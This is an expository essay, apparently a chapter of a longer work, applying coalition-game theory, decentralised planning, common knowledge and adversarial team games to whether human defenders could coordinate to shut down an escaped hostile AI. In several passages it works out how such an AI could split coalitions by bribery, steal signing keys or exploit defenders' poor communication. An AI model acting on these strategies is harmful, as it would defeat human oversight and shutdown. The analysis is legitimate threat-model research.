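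The human side has to find terms that satisfy its members because they decide separately and could leave, whereas a unified planner has no members to satisfy. This problem supports the argument from hardness better than the problem of dividing agents into teams does.

A coalition can hold together without proof that its agreement is stable. Even if the core is empty, meaning that under any agreement some group would gain by leaving, the coalition splits only if somebody finds such a group and persuades it to go. An AI trying to split the coalition therefore faces the same search that makes stability hard to confirm. If that search is too hard for the members, its difficulty may also protect them from the AI, much as some theorists hoped that computational hardness would protect elections from manipulation.

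The AI needs to find only one workable split, while the coalition is completely safe only if none exists. In additive hedonic games, members who want a stable division face a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but an AI that wants to break up an existing division faces only an NP problem. The AI can also start with small groups, which it can search as quickly as the members can.

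Some guarantees of stability are weak against an adversary that deliberately searches for groups that would gain by leaving. In *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) designed fast methods for two kinds of hedonic game that find divisions to which only a tiny fraction of all possible groups would object. They also cite simulations in which random games rarely had an empty core, and did so even less often as the number of agents grew. *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) shows that, for any game with payments, the values of a sample of groups can be used to find a division that is probably stable. These results suggest that a coalition can often be safe from groups that form by chance. But if one in 10¹⁵ of the possible groups in a hundred-member coalition would gain by leaving, there are still about 10¹⁵ such groups, and an adversary will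 not pick groups at random. Fioravanti and colleagues showed that their kind of guarantee can fail when an adversary chooses which groups are likely to form.

The AI can also make its search easier by paying a group to leave instead of finding one that already wants to. Computational hardness therefore protects a coalition best when most groups would lose a lot by leaving and the AI has little to offer. When the three members share exactly 1.5, for example, any pair could leave without losing anything, so a small bribe to any pair is enough and the AI doesn't need to search.

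On the other hand, the AI has to know what each member wants, and members have reason to hide their preferences from an enemy, although they may also hide them from each other. The group that leaves also has to agree on terms, and somebody may then split that group too. In the three-member example with v(N) at 1, A and B gain by leaving together, but C can immediately tempt one of them away. If A and B expect this, they may not leave.

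The bargaining set is a weaker standard of stability that takes account of such replies. One member can object to a division by pointing to a group that could do better without a second member, but the objection counts only if the second member has no good answer with a group of its own. Unlike the core, the bargaining set is never empty as long as some division gives everyone at least what they could get alone. However, Greco and colleagues proved that checking whether a division belongs to it is complete for the second level of the hierarchy, even in highway games.

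Members may also remember who left them. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) studies agents who value a partner less each time that partner abandons them. Under mild conditions, these agents eventually stop switching coalitions, even in games where they would otherwise switch forever, but they may end up apart. In one example, Alice wants to be alone and leaves whenever Bob joins her, until he stops trying to join her.

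## Acting together on separate information

Suppose a coalition has agreed on terms that nobody wants to abandon, and its members all want exactly the same outcome. No incentive problem remains, because they will follow any plan faithfully. But they still have to act while each of them sees only part of what is happening.

Researchers study such problems with three models:

- In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single planner always knows the state of the world, such as which networks the AI has infected. When the planner takes action a in state s, it earns an expected reward R(s, a), and the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy gives an action for every state and time.
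- In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner doesn't see the state. It gets observations that depend on the state, such as an alarm that sometimes fails to go off. A policy gives an action for every possible history of observations.
- In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several members each get their own observations and choose their own actions. The reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions together. A joint policy gives each member a rule that depends only on that member's own history.

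Deciding whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps, T, is P-complete for MDPs, PSPACE-complete for POMDPs and NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs.

These differences depend on having a deadline. Without one, POMDPs are undecidable under several ways of measuring reward, so no algorithm can solve every POMDP. A single planner with partial information then faces the same limit as a team.

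### Two operators who cannot talk

Suppose operators A and B run networks that back each other up. Each network independently has a 50% chance of being infected, and each operator can see only their own. If both networks are infected, exactly one should shut down for cleaning while the other carries emergency traffic. Otherwise, both should stay on or both should shut down. The operators can agree on rules in advance, but they can't talk after looking at their networks.

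A's choice when its network is clean has to match B's choice whether B's network is clean or infected. A's choice when its network is infected has to match B's choice when B's network is clean. All four choices therefore have to be the same, but the operators have to choose differently when both networks are infected. Every pair of rules fails in at least one of the four cases, so the operators fail at least a quarter of the time. A planner who could see both networks would never fail.

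The operators have only 16 pairs of rules to compare, so they can find a best pair by hand, and faster computers would not help them. Computation becomes an obstacle when members get many observations and must decide in advance what each would do after every possible series of them.

### The tiling proof

Bernstein and colleagues proved that team planning is NEXP-hard by translating a tiling puzzle into it. The puzzle is to fill an n × n grid with tiles of a few types. A list specifies which types can go side by side and which can go one above the other, and one corner needs a particular type. The number n is written in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous grid. Writing 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits, but a 1,024 × 1,024 grid has over a million squares, and each extra digit roughly quadruples the number of squares. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

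In the team version, chance picks two squares, and each of two members learns the position of one of them. Each member then names a tile for their own square. They earn 0 if they pass the following checks and −1 if they don't:

- If they have the same square, they must name the same tile.
- If the square is the special corner, the tile must be the required type.
- If the squares are next to each other, the two tiles must fit.

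Each member has to place a tile that fits a square they can't see. They can be certain of passing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so the best possible expected reward is 0 if a valid tiling exists and less than 0 if it doesn't. A fast method for planning the team's actions would therefore also solve the puzzle.

The members are like two suspects the police are questioning in separate rooms. If the police could ask about anything, the suspects would need to agree on a complete story beforehand. A single planner who saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit together, and could use different ones the next time.

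### Why a single planner has it easier

A single planner in a POMDP can summarise its entire history in a belief, which is a probability for each state of the world. For example, if it believes the AI is on one server with probability 0.7 and on another with probability 0.3, it needs only those numbers to choose its next action and can forget how it reached them.

A team member generally needs more than this. B's actions depend on what B has seen, so A has to estimate B's history as well as the AI's location. A may learn the same thing about the AI from two different histories of its own, but different things about B. If B's rule is fixed, A faces an ordinary POMDP in which B's history is part of the hidden state. But the best rule for B also depends on A's rule, and the number of possible histories grows quickly, reaching about a million after 20 steps with two possible observations at each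 step.

The number of policies is a misleading measure of difficulty. Suppose two members each have two actions and two possible observations, and act three times. Each member must choose an action for the start, for each of the two possible first observations, and for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. Those seven choices give each member 2⁷ = 128 policies, and the pair 2¹⁴ = 16,384 joint policies. A central planner who sees both members' observations has four joint actions and four possible joint observations, so it makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choices and has 4²¹ = 2⁴² policies, about 4.4 trillion.

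The central planner has far more policies to choose from, but its problem is easier. It can work backwards from the last step and find the best action for each history separately, which means considering four actions for each of 21 histories, or 84 options in all. The two members can't choose their actions separately, because A's best action after one history depends on what B would do after each history B might have, and B's best choices depend on what A would do after other histories.

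### Teams with easier problems

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, looked for kinds of team that face less of this difficulty. In their main example, two robots have to meet but can't see each other. Each knows its own position, and neither robot's movements affect the other's position. Each then needs to remember only its current position and the time, not the path it took. Planning for teams with this kind of independence is NP-complete. If there is only one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot can plan its own best route there, and the problem is P-complete.

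The independence disappears if the robots can push the same obstacle, because one robot's push can change where the other ends up. Operators who each clean their own network may be in the easier case. But if the AI moves to another network whenever one shuts down, each operator's action changes what the others face, and the easier result no longer applies.

Accepting a plan slightly worse than the best doesn't generally remove the difficulty either. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that approximating the best plan is still NEXP-hard for teams whose combined observations reveal the entire state.

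### What communication changes

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, worked out how the complexity depends on what members can see and what it costs them to talk. Each entry in the table is the class for which the problem is complete:

| What members see | No messages | Messages may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the entire state | P | P | P |
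| Their combined observations reveal the entire state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Their combined observations reveal only part of it | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP | NP |

If messages are free, sharing every observation is always best, because a fully informed team can still do anything a less informed team would have done. The members then act like a single planner. The biggest change is in the second row, where the team together has all the relevant facts but no member has all of them. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, without free messages, this case is NEXP-complete for three or more members. Their proof takes a two-member team and adds a third member who sees the whole state but can't affect the others, like an intelligence agency that knows where the AI is but can't tell anyone.

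A planning problem in a harder complexity class doesn't necessarily lead to a worse outcome for the team. Removing all of the team's sensors reduces the complexity from NEXP to NP, but Pynadath and Tambe would expect the team to do worse.

Goldman and Zilberstein agree that free communication can make planning much easier. They also studied messages that carry a penalty, such as for bandwidth or the risk of revealing information to competitors, and found that this kind of communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in the classes they studied. The worst case includes penalties so high that nobody ever sends a message, which leaves the team with its original problem.

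When communication reduces a team's reward only slightly, the team can avoid most of the difficulty by sharing everybody's observations at every step. Suppose each round of sharing subtracts c from the reward. Over T steps the team loses cT, and otherwise it does as well as a team that communicates without penalty. No plan can do better than that second team, so sharing at every step falls short of the best plan by at most cT. If a shutdown is worth 1,000 and each of 20 rounds of reports subtracts 1, the shortfall is at most 20, and the team has to solve only the single planner's problem.

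Members can also use a simple rule to decide when to talk. In a program called STEAM, a member announces that the team has reached its goal if τ × C > c, where τ is the probability that the others would otherwise carry on without knowing, C is the penalty for that mistake, and c is the penalty for sending a message. If there is a 10 percent chance of a mistake with a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 5, so a message with a penalty of 3 is worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of cases, but its rule takes almost no computation.

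Even if coalition members can exchange messages without limit, they still face a large planning problem. A hundred networks that can each be infected or clean have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, whether a coalition or a unified planner does the planning. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states may therefore still be far too slow.

### When there is too much to say

Sharing everything may also take too many messages. Suppose two agencies want to divide 100 specialist teams between them in the most valuable way, and each knows only the value to itself of each possible set of teams. Work by Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal implies that any method that always finds the best division must, in the worst case, exchange about 10²⁹ bits. At a billion bits a second, this would take about three trillion years.

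The problem is hard because the values need not follow any pattern. If the value of a set is the sum of its teams' values, each agency only has to send 100 numbers. A unified planner would not need messages between agencies, but it also could not store arbitrary values for 2¹⁰⁰ sets of teams.

Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour studied players who have their own goals and initially know only their own payoffs. They proved that reaching a Nash equilibrium can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of players. This supports the second premise of the argument from hardness more directly than the Dec-POMDP theorem does, because the communication required keeps growing as the number of players increases beyond two. They also found that the communication needed grows only polynomially if the players settle for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator can privately recommend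 an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. A coalition with a coordinator that everyone trusts may therefore need far less communication.

### Knowing that the others know

Some limits on coordination would remain even if everyone had unlimited computing power. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the coordinated-attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack at the same time. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

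General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A needs to know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on.

Suppose a plan guaranteed a joint attack after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes the one before it, until none are left. But with no messages, B would never hear about the attack. So no plan can guarantee a joint attack, even when every messenger happens to get through.

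The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds only one of these levels. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, and that unreliable messages can't create it. Messages that are sure to arrive but could take any length of time can't create it either. If a message takes either zero seconds or one second and nobody records when it was sent, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the generals never reach common knowledge.

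A public announcement can give people knowledge that they wouldn't get from being told the same thing privately. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads and can see each other's but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case he would see no mud. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no at first, but each then realises that the other must have seen mud, and both say yes the next time. If their father had told them separately, they would have learned nothing. Similarly, a government that privately warns a hundred operators about an escaped AI leaves each of them unsure what the others know, while a public broadcast largely removes that doubt.

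Real coalitions can usually accept a small risk of failure. If A sends five messengers, each with a 90 percent chance of getting through, and attacks regardless, B will hear of the plan with probability 0.99999. A shared clock also helps, because if everyone knows that messages always arrive within an hour, a message dated noon becomes common knowledge at one o'clock.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict about timing. They propose a version that covers what the sender knows when sending a message and what the receiver knows when getting it, even if these happen hours apart. In one of their examples, a general sends another general an emissary at around noon, and the emissary is certain to arrive within two hours. Both generals then have time to prepare for an attack at sundown, although neither has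 an accurate clock. A shutdown at a fixed time could work the same way if the orders were certain to arrive, but the new definition does not help when messages may get lost.

### Too many confirmations

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that two players can exchange many messages and still be no better able to coordinate than if they had never communicated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna. Conditions are normal with probability 0.51, and otherwise there is an emergency, which only Lizzi can see.

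Suppose Lizzi and Joanna each gain 1 if they both act in an emergency. Anyone who acts alone loses 2, while waiting never leads to a loss. In normal conditions, it is best for both to wait. In an emergency, Lizzi's computer sends Joanna's a message, and the computers automatically confirm every message they receive. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

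If Joanna receives nothing, conditions are normal with probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.049), or about 91 percent, so she waits. If Lizzi sees an emergency but gets no confirmation, the chance is about 53 percent that her message got lost and 47 percent that Joanna's reply did. Joanna waits if she received nothing, so acting would earn Lizzi at best 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.6, and Lizzi waits too. Joanna can work this out, so she also waits if she has received only one message. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both wait even after exchanging a hundred messages.

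Lizzi and Joanna would do better without the confirmations. If the computers sent only the first message, Lizzi would expect it to arrive 90 percent of the time. Acting would earn her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so she would act, and Joanna would act if she got the message.

A team that cared only about its total payoff could follow this plan even with the confirmations, and would earn 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 per emergency on average. Lizzi refuses because she bears the whole loss if she acts alone. The failure is partly an incentive problem, so it is weaker evidence that a coalition would fail if its members shared their losses.

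*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, as many states do when they negotiate. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough.

### Members who lie

Messages that arrive on time can still be false. Byzantine agreement requires all loyal members to make the same decision, even if up to f traitors tell different members different things, and to follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that, without signatures, this requires a group of more than 3f members.

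Suppose member A must give members B and C the same order. A tells B to shut down, but C tells B that A's order was to stay on. B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying. With a fourth member and only one traitor, the members can exchange reports of A's order and follow the majority. A hundred members can tolerate 33 traitors but not 34.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because C would have to show B an order signed by A. However, an AI that steals a member's signing key can sign messages as that member, who then counts as a traitor. Even with signatures, any method that doesn't use randomness may need f + 1 rounds of messages, or 34 rounds for 33 traitors. Computers could complete these rounds in seconds, but governments that consult their ministers in every round could take months.

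Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take any length of time and even one member may stop responding, no method without randomness can guarantee that a group reaches a decision. The other members can't tell whether the silent one has failed or is just slow. Both humans and AIs can avoid this result by using time limits or randomness.

### An AI whose parts cannot talk

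The Dec-POMDP theorem applies when members carry out a plan separately, no matter who computes the plan, so replacing a committee of human planners with one AI would not change the complexity class. The theorem also applies to an AI whose copies can't tell each other what they see. A hundred operators who share one goal and a reliable communication channel face the single planner's problem instead. The theorem supports the argument from hardness only to the extent that the humans communicate worse than the AI does.

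Each side can try to make communication harder for the other. An AI hiding on servers in dozens of countries risks detection whenever its copies exchange messages, and defenders can monitor or cut the links between them. The AI may be able to read the defenders' messages or disrupt the networks they use. How much its copies would know about one another is a separate question that needs evidence from real AI systems.

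Members who can't exchange messages may still be able to coordinate through something they all observe. Goldman and Zilberstein describe robots that agree in advance to meet in one place if it is sunny and in another if it isn't. Copies of an AI could use a public website in the same way, and human operators could use a radio broadcast. Goldman and Zilberstein leave such signals out of their complexity results.

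All these planning models also assume the world responds with fixed probabilities. A hostile AI could instead choose its moves to exploit whatever the defenders can't tell one another.

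## A team against a single opponent

Game theorists use adversarial team games to study opponents that exploit a team's lack of coordination. All team members get the same payoff, which the opponent tries to minimize. These games are the closest formal match to a human coalition facing an AI that acts as a unified planner.

Suppose the opponent hides behind one of two doors, and each member of the team picks a door without knowing where the opponent is. The team scores 1 if every member picks the opponent's door and 0 otherwise. Network operators could face this problem if an AI moved its last working copies between two groups of networks every night, and the operators could catch the copies only by all searching the right group at once.

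If the members can synchronise, they can flip one coin and all go to the same door, which wins half the time whatever the opponent does. If they can't, each has to flip their own coin. Two members then both pick the right door a quarter of the time, and ten members all do so once in 1,024 times.

No other probabilities guarantee more. If a member goes left with probability p, then p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. For two members, the probability that both go left times the probability that both go right is therefore at most 1/16. So at least one of those two probabilities is 1/4 or less, and the opponent can choose the corresponding door.

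*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the solution the two members reach here. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, each member chooses their own action at random, independently of the others, using the probabilities that maximize the payoff the team can guarantee. In the correlated version, the team instead assigns probabilities to whole combinations of actions, such as "everybody goes left".

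The guarantee of 1/4 holds even if the opponent knows the members' probabilities. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, shows that two members can guarantee 1/2 without synchronising if the opponent has to reveal its probabilities first. They both go to the door the opponent uses more often. Knowing an AI's habits well could therefore partly make up for poor synchronisation.

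### The price of uncorrelation

The price of uncorrelation is the best value a team can guarantee when its members synchronise their choices, divided by the best it can guarantee when they choose independently. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest possible ratio in one-shot games with no negative payoffs is exactly mⁿ⁻², where n is the number of players including the opponent and m is the number of actions each player has.

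With two members and two doors, n = 3 and m = 2, so the formula gives 2. This matches the example, where synchronising raises the guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2. With ten members, the formula gives 2⁹ = 512, and synchronising raises the guarantee from 1/1,024 to 1/2.

The loss can't be larger because the team can adapt its best synchronised plan. One member keeps their probabilities from that plan, and each of the other n − 2 members chooses evenly among the actions they sometimes take in it. Any combination of actions that had probability P in the original plan now has probability at least P/mⁿ⁻², so the team keeps at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of its payoff.

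The price grows exponentially with the number of members, which supports the second premise of the argument from hardness, that the burden grows with the number of deciders. But it depends heavily on how many members have to get it right. Here are the best guarantees for a hundred members and two doors:

| Members needed at the right door | Synchronised | Independent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
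| 51 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| 67 | 0.5 | 0.00044 | about 1,100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |

If 50 members are enough, the team can send 50 to each door and always win. A plan that doesn't need every member is therefore much easier to carry out independently, but keeping such a coalition from splitting takes a larger subsidy.

The disadvantage also matters only when a team has to be unpredictable. If a hundred operators agree to shut down everything at noon, and the AI can't escape even if it knows the plan, they have no reason to randomize their actions.

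### A shared secret

In a one-shot game, a team can avoid the whole loss if its members share a random signal that the opponent can't see. They could flip a coin a hundred times in advance and each keep a copy of the results, which would cover a hundred nights of searching. Farina points out that they don't need to communicate just before they act, because they can use a common clock to choose the next random number. An AI can read a clock too, so the rule that turns the time into a choice has to include a secret.

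If the AI gets the list, it can avoid the team every time. If each of the hundred members has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the team wins with probability about 0.18, half the chance that nobody leaks it. That is worse than 1/2 but far better than the 8 × 10⁻³¹ that a hundred independent members can guarantee.

If team members learn different things during the game, a signal agreed in advance is not enough, and they need to communicate during play. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, add a spy who sees which door the opponent chose but takes no other part in the game. If the spy can tell the others, the team always wins. If the members can only share a random signal beforehand, they still win only half the time with two doors and one time in a hundred with a hundred doors.

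These are worst cases. Celli and Gatti also measured the loss from not communicating in randomly generated games and found it extremely small. Random payoffs probably rarely require everyone to do the same thing, so these results may have little bearing on an AI that deliberately looks for situations where the defenders can't coordinate.

### Computing the team's best plan

For a one-shot game whose payoffs are written out in a table, linear programming quickly finds the best result that a single player can guarantee against everyone else. Finding the best result that a team of independent members can guarantee against a single opponent is NP-hard. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen et al., 2008) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even when the team has two members, every payoff is 0 or 1, and the answer may be off by a margin that shrinks slowly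 as the number of actions grows.

Here the computation is hard for the team but not for its opponent, even though both use the same payoff table. If the team's members share a secret random signal, they can also use linear programming. The table still doubles in size with each additional member who has two actions, as a unified planner's table would with each additional machine.

For a fixed margin of error, Hansen and colleagues also found a method that takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. Each member picks with equal probability from the entries in a short list of actions, where an action may appear more than once, and the method tries every combination of lists. Basilico and colleagues calculated that, for a team of two with ten actions per player, a version of this method needs more than 2⁸⁷ attempts to get within 0.1 of the best value. At a billion attempts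 a second, this would take about five billion years.

The problem is easier if the opponent has few options. Against an opponent with k actions, no team member needs to use more than k of their own actions. If k and the number of players are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A game with two doors can be solved by hand.

Sequential games can be hard to solve even if the members share a random signal. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2023) describes a proof that uses a game with two members and no opponent. Chance picks a rule from a long list, such as "network A stays on, or network B shuts down, or network C shuts down". The first member sees the rule and names one of its networks. The second member hears only that name and says "on" or "off". The team scores if this answer satisfies the rule.

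The second member's best plan is a list of settings that satisfies as many rules as possible, and finding it is NP-hard. A fixed plan is already best, so a random signal wouldn't help, and the price of uncorrelation is 1. In the game with two doors, the best plan is obvious, but the price of uncorrelation can be enormous. A team can therefore face either a loss in value or a hard computation without the other.

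For sequential games against a single opponent with perfect memory, deciding whether the team can guarantee a given value is NP-complete, with or without a shared signal. This is a lower complexity class than NEXP, the class for Dec-POMDPs, because the game's description lists every way the game could go, which makes it much longer than a Dec-POMDP's description.

The AI faces the same difficulty. If the team shares a signal, the highest payoff the team can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit it, so both sides have to compute the same number. The AI could plan as if the members could talk freely, a problem that Celli and Gatti showed takes only polynomial time to solve, but it might then defend against moves that the team can't make.

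Sharing even some of their information makes the team's problem easier. Zhang and colleagues found a method that takes more computation the more the members know privately. Suppose two members choose between two actions at a time, each sees what the other does, and each has ten possible private observations. Ignoring factors that are polynomial in the size of the game, the bound on computation is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If they share enough to leave only five possible private observations each, the bound falls to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

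### Finding any equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is easier to find than the team's best plan, because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But it can be much worse for the team. Suppose both members always go left and the opponent always goes right. A member who switched to the right would be there alone and still score nothing, so this is an equilibrium in which the team never wins. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff for the team, and finding it is the NP-hard problem.

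Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, set out how hard it is to find any Nash equilibrium when the members of a team choose independently:

| Sides | Complexity | Precision at which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | P | Exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Error of 1 divided by a polynomial |

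Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that the CLS result holds even for a team of two. Without an opponent, two teammates could look up the combination of actions with the highest payoff. The proof makes their problem hard by adding an opponent that punishes them for using different strategies.

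CLS-completeness is a weak obstacle in practice because it concerns very precise answers. According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024), CLS-hardness makes it unlikely that any method can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision. But *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the most that any player could still gain by changing strategy. A team that accepts an error of 1 percent can therefore find an equilibrium fairly quickly, though it may be a bad one.

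### Loyal members and known rules

All these results assume that the members share one payoff and are completely loyal. A real operator may prefer to leave the searching to others, or may secretly be working for the AI. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) describe team games as considerably more challenging when players don't know who is on which team.

The results also assume that everybody knows the rules. If the AI can use a third door that the team doesn't know about, the guarantee of 1/2 falls to zero.

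The games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The team's guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, since it holds whatever the opponent does. But an AI with goals that aren't directly opposed to the team's might not try to hold the team to that guaranteed minimum, and both sides might prefer some deal to fighting, which a zero-sum game rules out.

### An AI that is also a team

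If the AI side consists of several independent agents with one goal, the game becomes team against team, and finding an equilibrium becomes harder. The problem is PPAD-complete even with two members on each side, which makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in games where the players' interests can conflict in any way. Accepting moderate precision no longer makes the problem easy, because unless P equals PPAD, no algorithm can find an equilibrium to within an error of ε in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. It is not known whether the problem stays hard when the allowed error is fixed, for example at 1 percent.

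The extra difficulty depends on how the AI agents affect one another. In games where payoffs are sums of interactions between pairs of players, the problem stays in CLS if the AI agents interact only with members of the human team.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in sequential games, deciding what a team can guarantee against another team is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when teammates on neither side can share random signals. When teammates on both sides can share them, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and lies within the second level. Theorists believe both problems are strictly harder than the corresponding problem against a single opponent.

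A divided AI can lose value because its agents choose independently, so it isn't a stronger opponent just because the game is harder to analyze. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) gives an example with two teams of equal size, in which each player chooses 0 or 1. A team wins if its members all make the same choice and the other team's members don't. If both teams are unanimous, the first team wins when their choices match and the second wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, they draw.

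If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two synchronised teams would each average 0. But if the ten members of a team have to choose independently and their opponents know their probabilities, the opponents can average at least 0.998 by all making the same choice. An AI made of ten agents that can't synchronise would lose just as badly to human defenders who can. Its agents could avoid this loss if they all started with the same secret list of random numbers.

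## Whether worst-case results bind people or machines

A proof of worst-case hardness does not show how hard any particular instance is. A hundred operators planning a shutdown face one instance, and so does the AI they are trying to stop. Writers on AI have argued for years about how much such proofs matter in practice, but they have mostly asked whether hardness would limit an AI and rarely whether it would limit people.

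### The claim that hardness limits any intelligence

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to several versions of the claim that computational complexity limits AI. In one, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that an AI could not improve itself explosively, because designing minds probably gets harder much faster than the minds get better. He calculates that if the work grows with the square of intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the machine could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

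Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can work on them need not fear for their jobs. He cites chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes so far. But these games are also formally hard in their general form, and computers now beat every human at both.

Keith Adams argues more broadly in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because nobody has defined it precisely. Hardness does have a precise definition, and it limits every program on every conventional computer, however clever the program is. Adams suggests that people who want to contain an AI should build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also expects an AI to run into hard problems everywhere, even if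 nobody puts them there.

These writers cite hardness theorems as a reason to worry less about AI. In the argument from hardness, the same theorems are a reason to doubt that humans can coordinate against it. Both conclusions depend on worst-case results constraining real planners. If an AI can get around those limits, a human coalition with good computers may be able to as well, unless it faces different problems or has fewer resources.

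### Ways around a worst case

Gwern reconstructs the claim as a chain of assumptions. Most tasks that matter are hard, and no agent can solve large instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals, gains only slightly more from doing so, and ends up only slightly better off in the long run. Gwern thinks each step is doubtful or false.

The assumption that most tasks are hard depends on wanting a method that is always exact and works on every instance. A planner can give up some of this:

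- **Typical cases:** Many instances of NP-hard problems are easy. Researchers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 points, although the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.
- **Approximation:** A nearly optimal plan is often much cheaper. By 2007, researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible one.
- **Special structure:** A method can exploit whatever is unusual about the instances it will meet. Naam's own example of a hard problem was protein folding, but the system AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins, which are far from arbitrary.
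- **Randomisation:** If a random search has a 10 percent chance of finding a good plan, fifty independent searches will all fail only about 0.5 percent of the time. Few theorists expect randomness to make NP-hard problems easy in the worst case.
- **Changing the problem:** A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Network operators who can't compute the smallest set of sites that would strand an AI can close all of them, if they can bear the loss of service.

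The next assumption, that the best agent is only slightly ahead, leaves out speed and computing budget. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem and, by design, exclude how long each step takes and how many machines are available. Two planners can face the same growth while one runs thousands of times faster.

A small advantage can also add up over repeated contests. Gwern compares a 2016 chess program with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that the program would score about 94 percent. If that is its chance of winning each game, it has about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a best-of-five match. But a coalition that shuts everything down at once may give the AI only one contest.

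The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that P ≠ NP would limit brains and computers alike, so it gives no reason to expect either to win. To defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems. Human defenders don't need an optimal plan either.

Hardness proofs are still useful evidence because they show that a planner who does well on large instances must be relying on something, such as special structure or a tolerance for error. One can then ask whether a coalition in a crisis would have it.

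### Moving television stations

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies. Stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) describes the problem, which covered 2,993 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.7 million rules of the form "if station A uses channel X, station B can't use channel Y". Deciding whether a set of stations fits into a set of channels is NP-complete. The number of ways to assign the stations to 29 channels has more than 4,000 digits.

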